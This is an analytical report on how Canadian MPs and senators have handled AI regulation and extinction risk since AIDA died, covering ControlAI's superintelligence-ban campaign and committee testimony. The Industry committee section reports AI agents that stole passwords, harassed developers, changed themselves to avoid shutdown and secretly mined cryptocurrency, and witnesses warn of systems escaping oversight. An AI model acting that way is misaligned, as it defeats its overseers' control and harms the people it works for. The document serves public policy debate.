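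The rest of C-412 dealt with protecting children online. Platforms would have had to take "reasonable steps" to protect minors from harms such as bullying, sexual exploitation and addictive design, and to let children turn off personalized recommendations. Parents could have sued. The bill put these duties in the statute, as she had wanted for AI, and left cabinet to decide mostly matters such as the form of notices. But courts would have had to decide what "reasonable steps" meant, and with fines of up to $25 million, the bill relied on penalties about as much as AIDA did.

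### From AGI to children and jobs

C-412 died with the session, and Rempel Garner introduced a revised version, C-216, in June 2025. In *No Brainer*, she presented it as an alternative to the Liberals' plans for an online harms regulator. She argued that Parliament should decide what platforms owed to children, not officials in a "closed-door regulatory process", and that a regulator like Britain's Ofcom would annoy the Americans during trade talks. In 2024 she had worried about trade deals forcing other countries' rules on Canada, but now she cited American objections as a reason for Canada not to create such a regulator. She expected a vote soon because she had drawn a high place in the lottery for members' bills, but openparliament.ca's *Promotion of Safety in the Digital Age Act* (2025) lists C-216 as not in the queue for debate.

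The government later put deepfakes in its criminal justice bill, C-16. In April 2026 Rempel Garner said she had been repeating the point "ad nauseum for three years" and that a simple change to the Criminal Code could have dealt with deepfakes long before. She has a good case on the delay. But several advocates quoted in *As feds look to criminalize deepfakes, advocates want a way to erase* (Taylor, 2026) said that victims mainly want the pictures taken down. Suzie Dunn, who studies deepfakes at Dalhousie University, thought regulating platforms would do more than criminal law. The Liberals' earlier online harms bill would have required removal within 24 hours, but the Conservatives opposed the bill over its regulator and what they saw as censorship.

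Rempel Garner also began writing about AI's effect on work. In a summer 2025 article, she wrote that AI was replacing entry-level jobs "at an alarmingly rapid pace". A lawyer, an accountant and a consultant had told her that their firms were hiring fewer juniors or none. She also cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In her 2023 speech, she had called learning to prompt AI "vital" for workers, but she now wrote that this advice was already going out of date and that nobody knew which skills young people would need.

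Rempel Garner proposed sharply cutting temporary foreign labour so that young Canadians could get the remaining entry-level jobs. This doesn't fit the problem well, because by her own description many of the foreign workers were in low-skilled jobs, and cutting their numbers would not bring back the junior posts at law firms. She could reply that any first job teaches something, but she had also written that the skills still in demand came from decades of senior experience.

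The evidence so far is less alarming than her article. Wyonch (2026) found that about 19% of Canadian businesses used AI, up from 12% a year earlier and 6% the year before that, and described steady growth without rapid acceleration. The Logic reported that the employment rate for Canadians aged 15 to 24 was well below its 2023 level but had mostly been rising again. Neither finding rules out Amodei's forecast, which runs to 2030, and business use of AI tripled in two years.

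Her two 2025 pieces are about harms that voters can already see, and neither mentions a pause on deployment or an international agency. The article on jobs is openly partisan, whereas the 2023 speech asked all parties to work together. She still distrusts both regulators and technology companies.

### The case against shelving AIDA

Rempel Garner's party took a similar line on AIDA, the AI part of Bill C-27. When the House debated splitting the bill in November 2023, the Conservatives called AIDA weak and outdated and said it lacked consultation (openparliament.ca, 2023). The best reply is that Parliament could have fixed the bill. The Industry committee got a much fuller text from the government, which would not have happened if the bill had stopped where Rempel Garner wanted it to. She made much the same point when she defended C-216 in 2025, writing that someone should table "a decent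 starting point" and that MPs should then improve it together.

Rempel Garner could answer that AIDA was not a decent starting point, and that she had offered an alternative, which was to take it out of C-27 and start again in public. Her opposition did not kill AIDA, which got stuck behind a dispute about privacy after the government refused to split the bill.

The rethink Rempel Garner wanted did not happen. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and toward getting people to use AI. Canada published a national AI strategy in 2026. Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Cynthia Khoo's complaint that the strategy paid little attention to regulation or human rights and left individuals to protect themselves. Even if AIDA had passed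 in mid-2024, its first regulations would have been due only around mid-2026, so Canada lost less time than it might seem, though it did lose the statute whose details those regulations would have supplied.

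## What have MPs and senators said and done about AI risk since the bill died?

In June 2026, about seventeen months after the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) died with Bill C-27, more than 30 MPs and senators asked Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. The ban would apply to systems that nobody had yet built, whereas most of AIDA's duties would have fallen on companies with products such as hiring software.

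### The superintelligence statement

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, organised the appeal. In its *Campaign Statement*, the supporters accept that many AI systems are benign but say superintelligent ones could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". They point out that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction, yet several groups are competing to build superintelligence. They want Canada to make protection from superintelligence a national security priority and to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, in which countries would promise not to build it and would check on one another.

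The statement's claim that experts put the risk of extinction "on par with nuclear war" is a little loose. The signatories of the best-known warning, from 2023, asked the world to make that risk a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not say how likely extinction was or ask for a ban. Defining superintelligence by the damage it could do is also a problem for anyone who has to write a treaty, because inspectors would need a test that works before a system can do that damage.

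The Liberal MPs who had signed by early June were Judy Sgro, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, all former cabinet ministers. The Conservative MPs were William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen, and the one independent was Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay. Of the four senators, Kim Pate and Tony Loffreda sat with the Independent Senators Group, Colin Deacon with the Canadian Senators Group and Mary Jane McCallum with the Conservatives. The names published that month did not include Michelle Rempel Garner, who had started a technology caucus with Deacon, or any New Democrat or Green.

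That makes only twelve people. The thirteenth name was Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs. The total at the launch was 33, so the Bloc must have supplied 21, or almost two-thirds. A position taken by all of a party's MPs probably matters more than the same number of signatures from individual MPs across parties. But the total is weak evidence of opinion among the Liberals and Conservatives, who hold most of the seats in the House and had seven MPs on the list.

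The launch came a few days before the government released its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Senators Paulette Senior, Judy White and Jim Quinn soon joined, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, added his endorsement (AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*). By late November, more than 40 parliamentarians, about one in ten, supported the statement.

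### A year of briefings

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Yoshua Bengio, runs ControlAI's campaign in Canada. He first met with a parliamentarian in July 2025. ControlAI counted more than 120 MPs and senators briefed in just over nine months, including 34 whom Buteau met in February 2026. By November he had briefed more than 135, he wrote under the pen name Ishual in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026). That total included over 100 MPs, about three in ten of all MPs, and over 20 senators. Each briefing lasted at least half an hour.

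Roughly two-thirds of the people Buteau met have not signed, even assuming that every supporter attended a briefing first. The number of signatures isn't a measure of how many he persuaded, because a minister can't easily join a campaign against the government's own policy, and some MPs may accept the danger but think a ban is unworkable.

In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also wrote that the group's work had led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The group may well have influenced who testified, since the witnesses included Miotti, Buteau and several of their allies. But it is less likely to be the reason committees took up AI at all, since they had started doing so before ControlAI arrived.

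### Extinction risk at the Ethics committee

In September 2025, the House committee on ethics, privacy and access to information agreed to study the challenges of AI and its regulation. Only three parties had votes on the committee. The New Democrats had none because they had won seven seats in that year's election, too few for places on committees.

On December 1, 2025, the committee heard Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy told members that he advised ControlAI, and Alfour said he had helped found it. They explained that engineers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and can't fully explain or predict what the systems do. AI companies are now trying to automate AI research. Leahy warned that if AI systems become good enough to build better ones, it might already be too late to step in.

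Leahy asked that the government publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, start negotiating a ban, and prevent anyone from building it in Canada (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a precedent, since rival powers had agreed through it to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

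Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative from Quebec, asked whether Canada would just fall behind if it stopped and other countries didn't. His colleague Michael Barrett later asked the same thing about Russia and China, and whether Canada might need advanced models to defend itself against theirs. The witnesses answered that nobody can control a superintelligent system, so the country that builds one loses along with everyone else, and Canada gives up nothing by abstaining. Before that point, they said, there is a real race, because owners can still control stronger systems and gain large benefits from them. They said treaties are meant to deal with that stage.

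This only partly answers Barrett. The witnesses also told the committee that developers probably wouldn't recognise the first superintelligent system until it was too late. A ban would therefore have to apply earlier, to what they called precursors, such as very large data centres and AI that does AI research. Countries want some of these for their economies and armies. The argument that everyone loses therefore applies only to superintelligence itself, while the difficult negotiations would be over precursors that benefit somebody.

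Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, agreed with the witnesses about the risk, but asked whether they wanted to halt the development of AI or its use, given that Canadians mostly use systems from abroad. The witnesses did not want to stop people using today's AI. Sari also doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, because borders matter for them in a way they don't for software. The witnesses partly agreed. They said that uranium ore is bulky and satellites can spot centrifuges, and that data centres are also hard to hide, but that nobody can take back a model once its developer has released it openly.

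Luc Thériault of the Bloc asked what a precursor was and how anyone could restrict one. He also brought up an idea from Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Bourgon had told the committee the week before that a global shutdown of advanced AI was not politically feasible yet, so countries should build the legal and technical means to order one later. Leahy and Alfour liked the idea of stop buttons in data centres but did not want to wait for a superintelligent system to appear before pressing them.

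Other members brought the discussion back to Canadian policy. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, noted that the current national AI strategy put commercialization first and standards second, and asked if that was the right order. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked how important it was to have a public body like the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced systems. Alfour thought such a body was useful, but said measuring alone was no longer enough. Lapointe called the testimony "very disturbing" and hoped for global rules. In the House of Commons transcript, members of all three parties treat extinction as a serious possibility, although they heard from only these two witnesses, who agreed with each other.

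### A ban, or a safety test?

The committee heard three more researchers on February 2, 2026, and their proposals differed. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, thought superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted. He rejected the argument that China will build it if America doesn't, pointing out that very few factories can make the necessary chips. He said getting rid of those chips and factories would stop the race, and would be justified if nothing less drastic worked.

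Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, also wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, but only until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public accepted it. ControlAI's statement has no such condition. Aguirre wanted companies to make narrower tools in the meantime, for work such as detecting cancer or predicting how proteins fold. He also wanted the law to hold users and developers liable for what AI systems do.

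His colleague Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that Canada regulates AI less than sandwiches. He said a health inspector can close a café with rats in its kitchen, but nobody can stop the owner from selling an AI girlfriend to 12-year-olds. He wanted something like quick clinical trials before a company releases a chatbot for children, which is close to what Rempel Garner proposed in 2023. He thought the same law would protect Canada against loss of control, since no company could prove that its system wouldn't overthrow the government. But like her proposal, his plan would not cover a system that escaped from a laboratory before release.

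Barrett asked Aguirre what would make companies change course while their current one was profitable. Aguirre answered that drug companies also seek profit and still have to get approval. Lapointe noted that the committee had heard from only one woman on the subject and asked whether female researchers saw the dangers differently. Krueger attributed the imbalance to the small number of women in the field and named several who shared his concerns, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence, Number 025* (2026).

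Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who testified in November 2025, did not want a new regime. He told the members that "newer doesn't mean better" and that jurists have long preferred to apply old law to new technology, though he added that this did not mean doing nothing (House of Commons). He has a point about many of the harms AIDA was meant to deal with, because Canada already has laws against discrimination and fraud. It is harder to see how old law helps with loss of control, because courts mostly act after the damage is done, and nobody could bring a case after human extinction.

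At a January 2026 committee hearing, the group AI Governance and Safety Canada asked for hearings across the country so the public could learn about AI and have a say in the main decisions (House of Commons). The committee's study of AI then slowed down. By late April, its Conservative chair, John Brassard, was complaining that competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship were keeping members from working on AI (The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026)).

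### Industry and culture

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, where AIDA had stalled, agreed in September 2025 to study the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in Canada's strategic industries (*Evidence, Number 041*, 2026). This time it had no bill to amend. Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, reported that the committee had covered AI in defence, autonomous weapons and public trust, held its last meeting on June 16, 2026, and planned to report in the fall.

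Loss of control came up there too. One witness described AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had stolen passwords, harassed developers and changed themselves to avoid being shut down, often in pursuit of a mundane goal. An agent at the Chinese company Alibaba had secretly started mining cryptocurrency while working on an unrelated task. Incidents like these are better evidence for a committee than a forecast about 2030, because engineers can examine what happened. They show that companies can't always control what agents do, but not that a future agent could escape for good, which the witness also feared.

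The House's Heritage committee made a much more modest recommendation in April 2026. Its members want the government to require clear, standardized labels on AI-generated content across all relevant sectors, including broadcasters and digital platforms (CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026)). This would bring back a small part of AIDA, whose November 2023 amendments included a similar duty.

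### Three Senate committees

By 2026 three Senate committees were studying AI. Paulette Senior's Human Rights committee produced the Senate of Canada report *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, on the technology's risks and opportunities. The report introduces AI as promising for the economy and notes that some sectors have already benefited. The committee also heard from ControlAI and accepted a written submission from it, though a human rights study would normally focus on bias and privacy. Senior then signed the superintelligence statement in June, but on her own behalf, so her signature doesn't commit the committee to a ban.

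Rosemary Moodie's Social Affairs committee looked at AI's impact on Canada as a whole. For its report, it had to define terms including digital sovereignty, data sovereignty and Indigenous data sovereignty, and the First Nations Technology Council was among the groups that sent it briefs. These terms concern a different kind of control from the one Leahy talked about. A country worried about sovereignty wants to control its own data and computers instead of leaving them to foreign companies, but it could do that and still be unable to control a superintelligent system running on its own machines.

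Moodie also opened a Senate inquiry, which lets senators debate a subject without a vote, on the need for safe and productive AI. Speaking on June 9, 2026, Paul Prosper mentioned uses of AI ranging from summarizing medical appointments to, according to reports, firing missiles in Iran. He then cited an article from the day before about technology companies cooperating to stop AI-designed bioweapons (Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Such weapons are a catastrophic risk, but one that comes from people misusing AI. A ban on superintelligence might not help much, because a terrorist could get dangerous advice from a much less capable system.

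The Transport and Communications committee, under Larry Smith, examined AI in the information and communication technology sector. It heard both kinds of concern on one panel, from Leahy, by then ControlAI's director for the United States, and Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary (Senate of Canada).

### Evan Solomon's answer

Evan Solomon, the Liberal MP and AI minister, is the person best placed to act on any of this. He began by promising less emphasis on warnings and regulation. In December 2025, Thériault complained that Solomon did not want to meet the Ethics committee. Solomon appeared before it on February 5, 2026, three days after Krueger, Aguirre and Tegmark (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence, Number 026*, 2026).

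By September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action. At a conference in Montreal on September 16, someone asked Solomon directly whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. He replied, "We take all the risks seriously." He called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing" but said that such warnings weren't new and that Canada had already done a lot.

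The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) gives his two main examples. The AI Safety Institute received $50 million in the national AI strategy. Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop Scientist AI, a new kind of AI that would be trustworthy from the start.

The funding is substantial, especially $300 million for a non-profit working on AI safety. It also suits a country that is strong in research and has little power over American companies. But the companies Coxon accused could carry on as before, even if the institute finds that a system is dangerous or Bengio's team builds a safer one. Solomon could fairly reply that a Canadian law wouldn't stop them either. ControlAI's supporters would agree, which is why they want a treaty. Solomon's answer in Montreal didn't address whether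 Canada should try to negotiate one.

The government has been more willing to legislate on harms that people already see. Its June 2026 bill, C-34, covers chatbots. That month, a federal department said the government was committed to using legislation to make sure digital platforms have safeguards against credible risks of harm. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, thought regulators and companies might be able to deal with chatbots that encourage self-harm. He was more worried about people becoming attached to software from a company that doesn't have their interests at heart (The Canadian Press (2026)).

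### A committee for AI

By December 2026, MPs had so many AI studies under way that some wanted a permanent House committee on AI. Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that the proposal was attracting interest from more than one party. Unlike Deacon and Rempel Garner's caucus, such a committee could summon witnesses, and AI would not have to compete for time with the Ethics committee's other work. Members would also have time to learn the subject and hear from people with opposing views.

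One drawback of a new committee is that the existing ones might leave it questions they know more about, such as those raised by AI in hiring, broadcasting and weapons. The case for a new committee is stronger for extinction risk, which has come up at the Ethics and Industry committees and at two Senate committees but isn't the main business of any of them.
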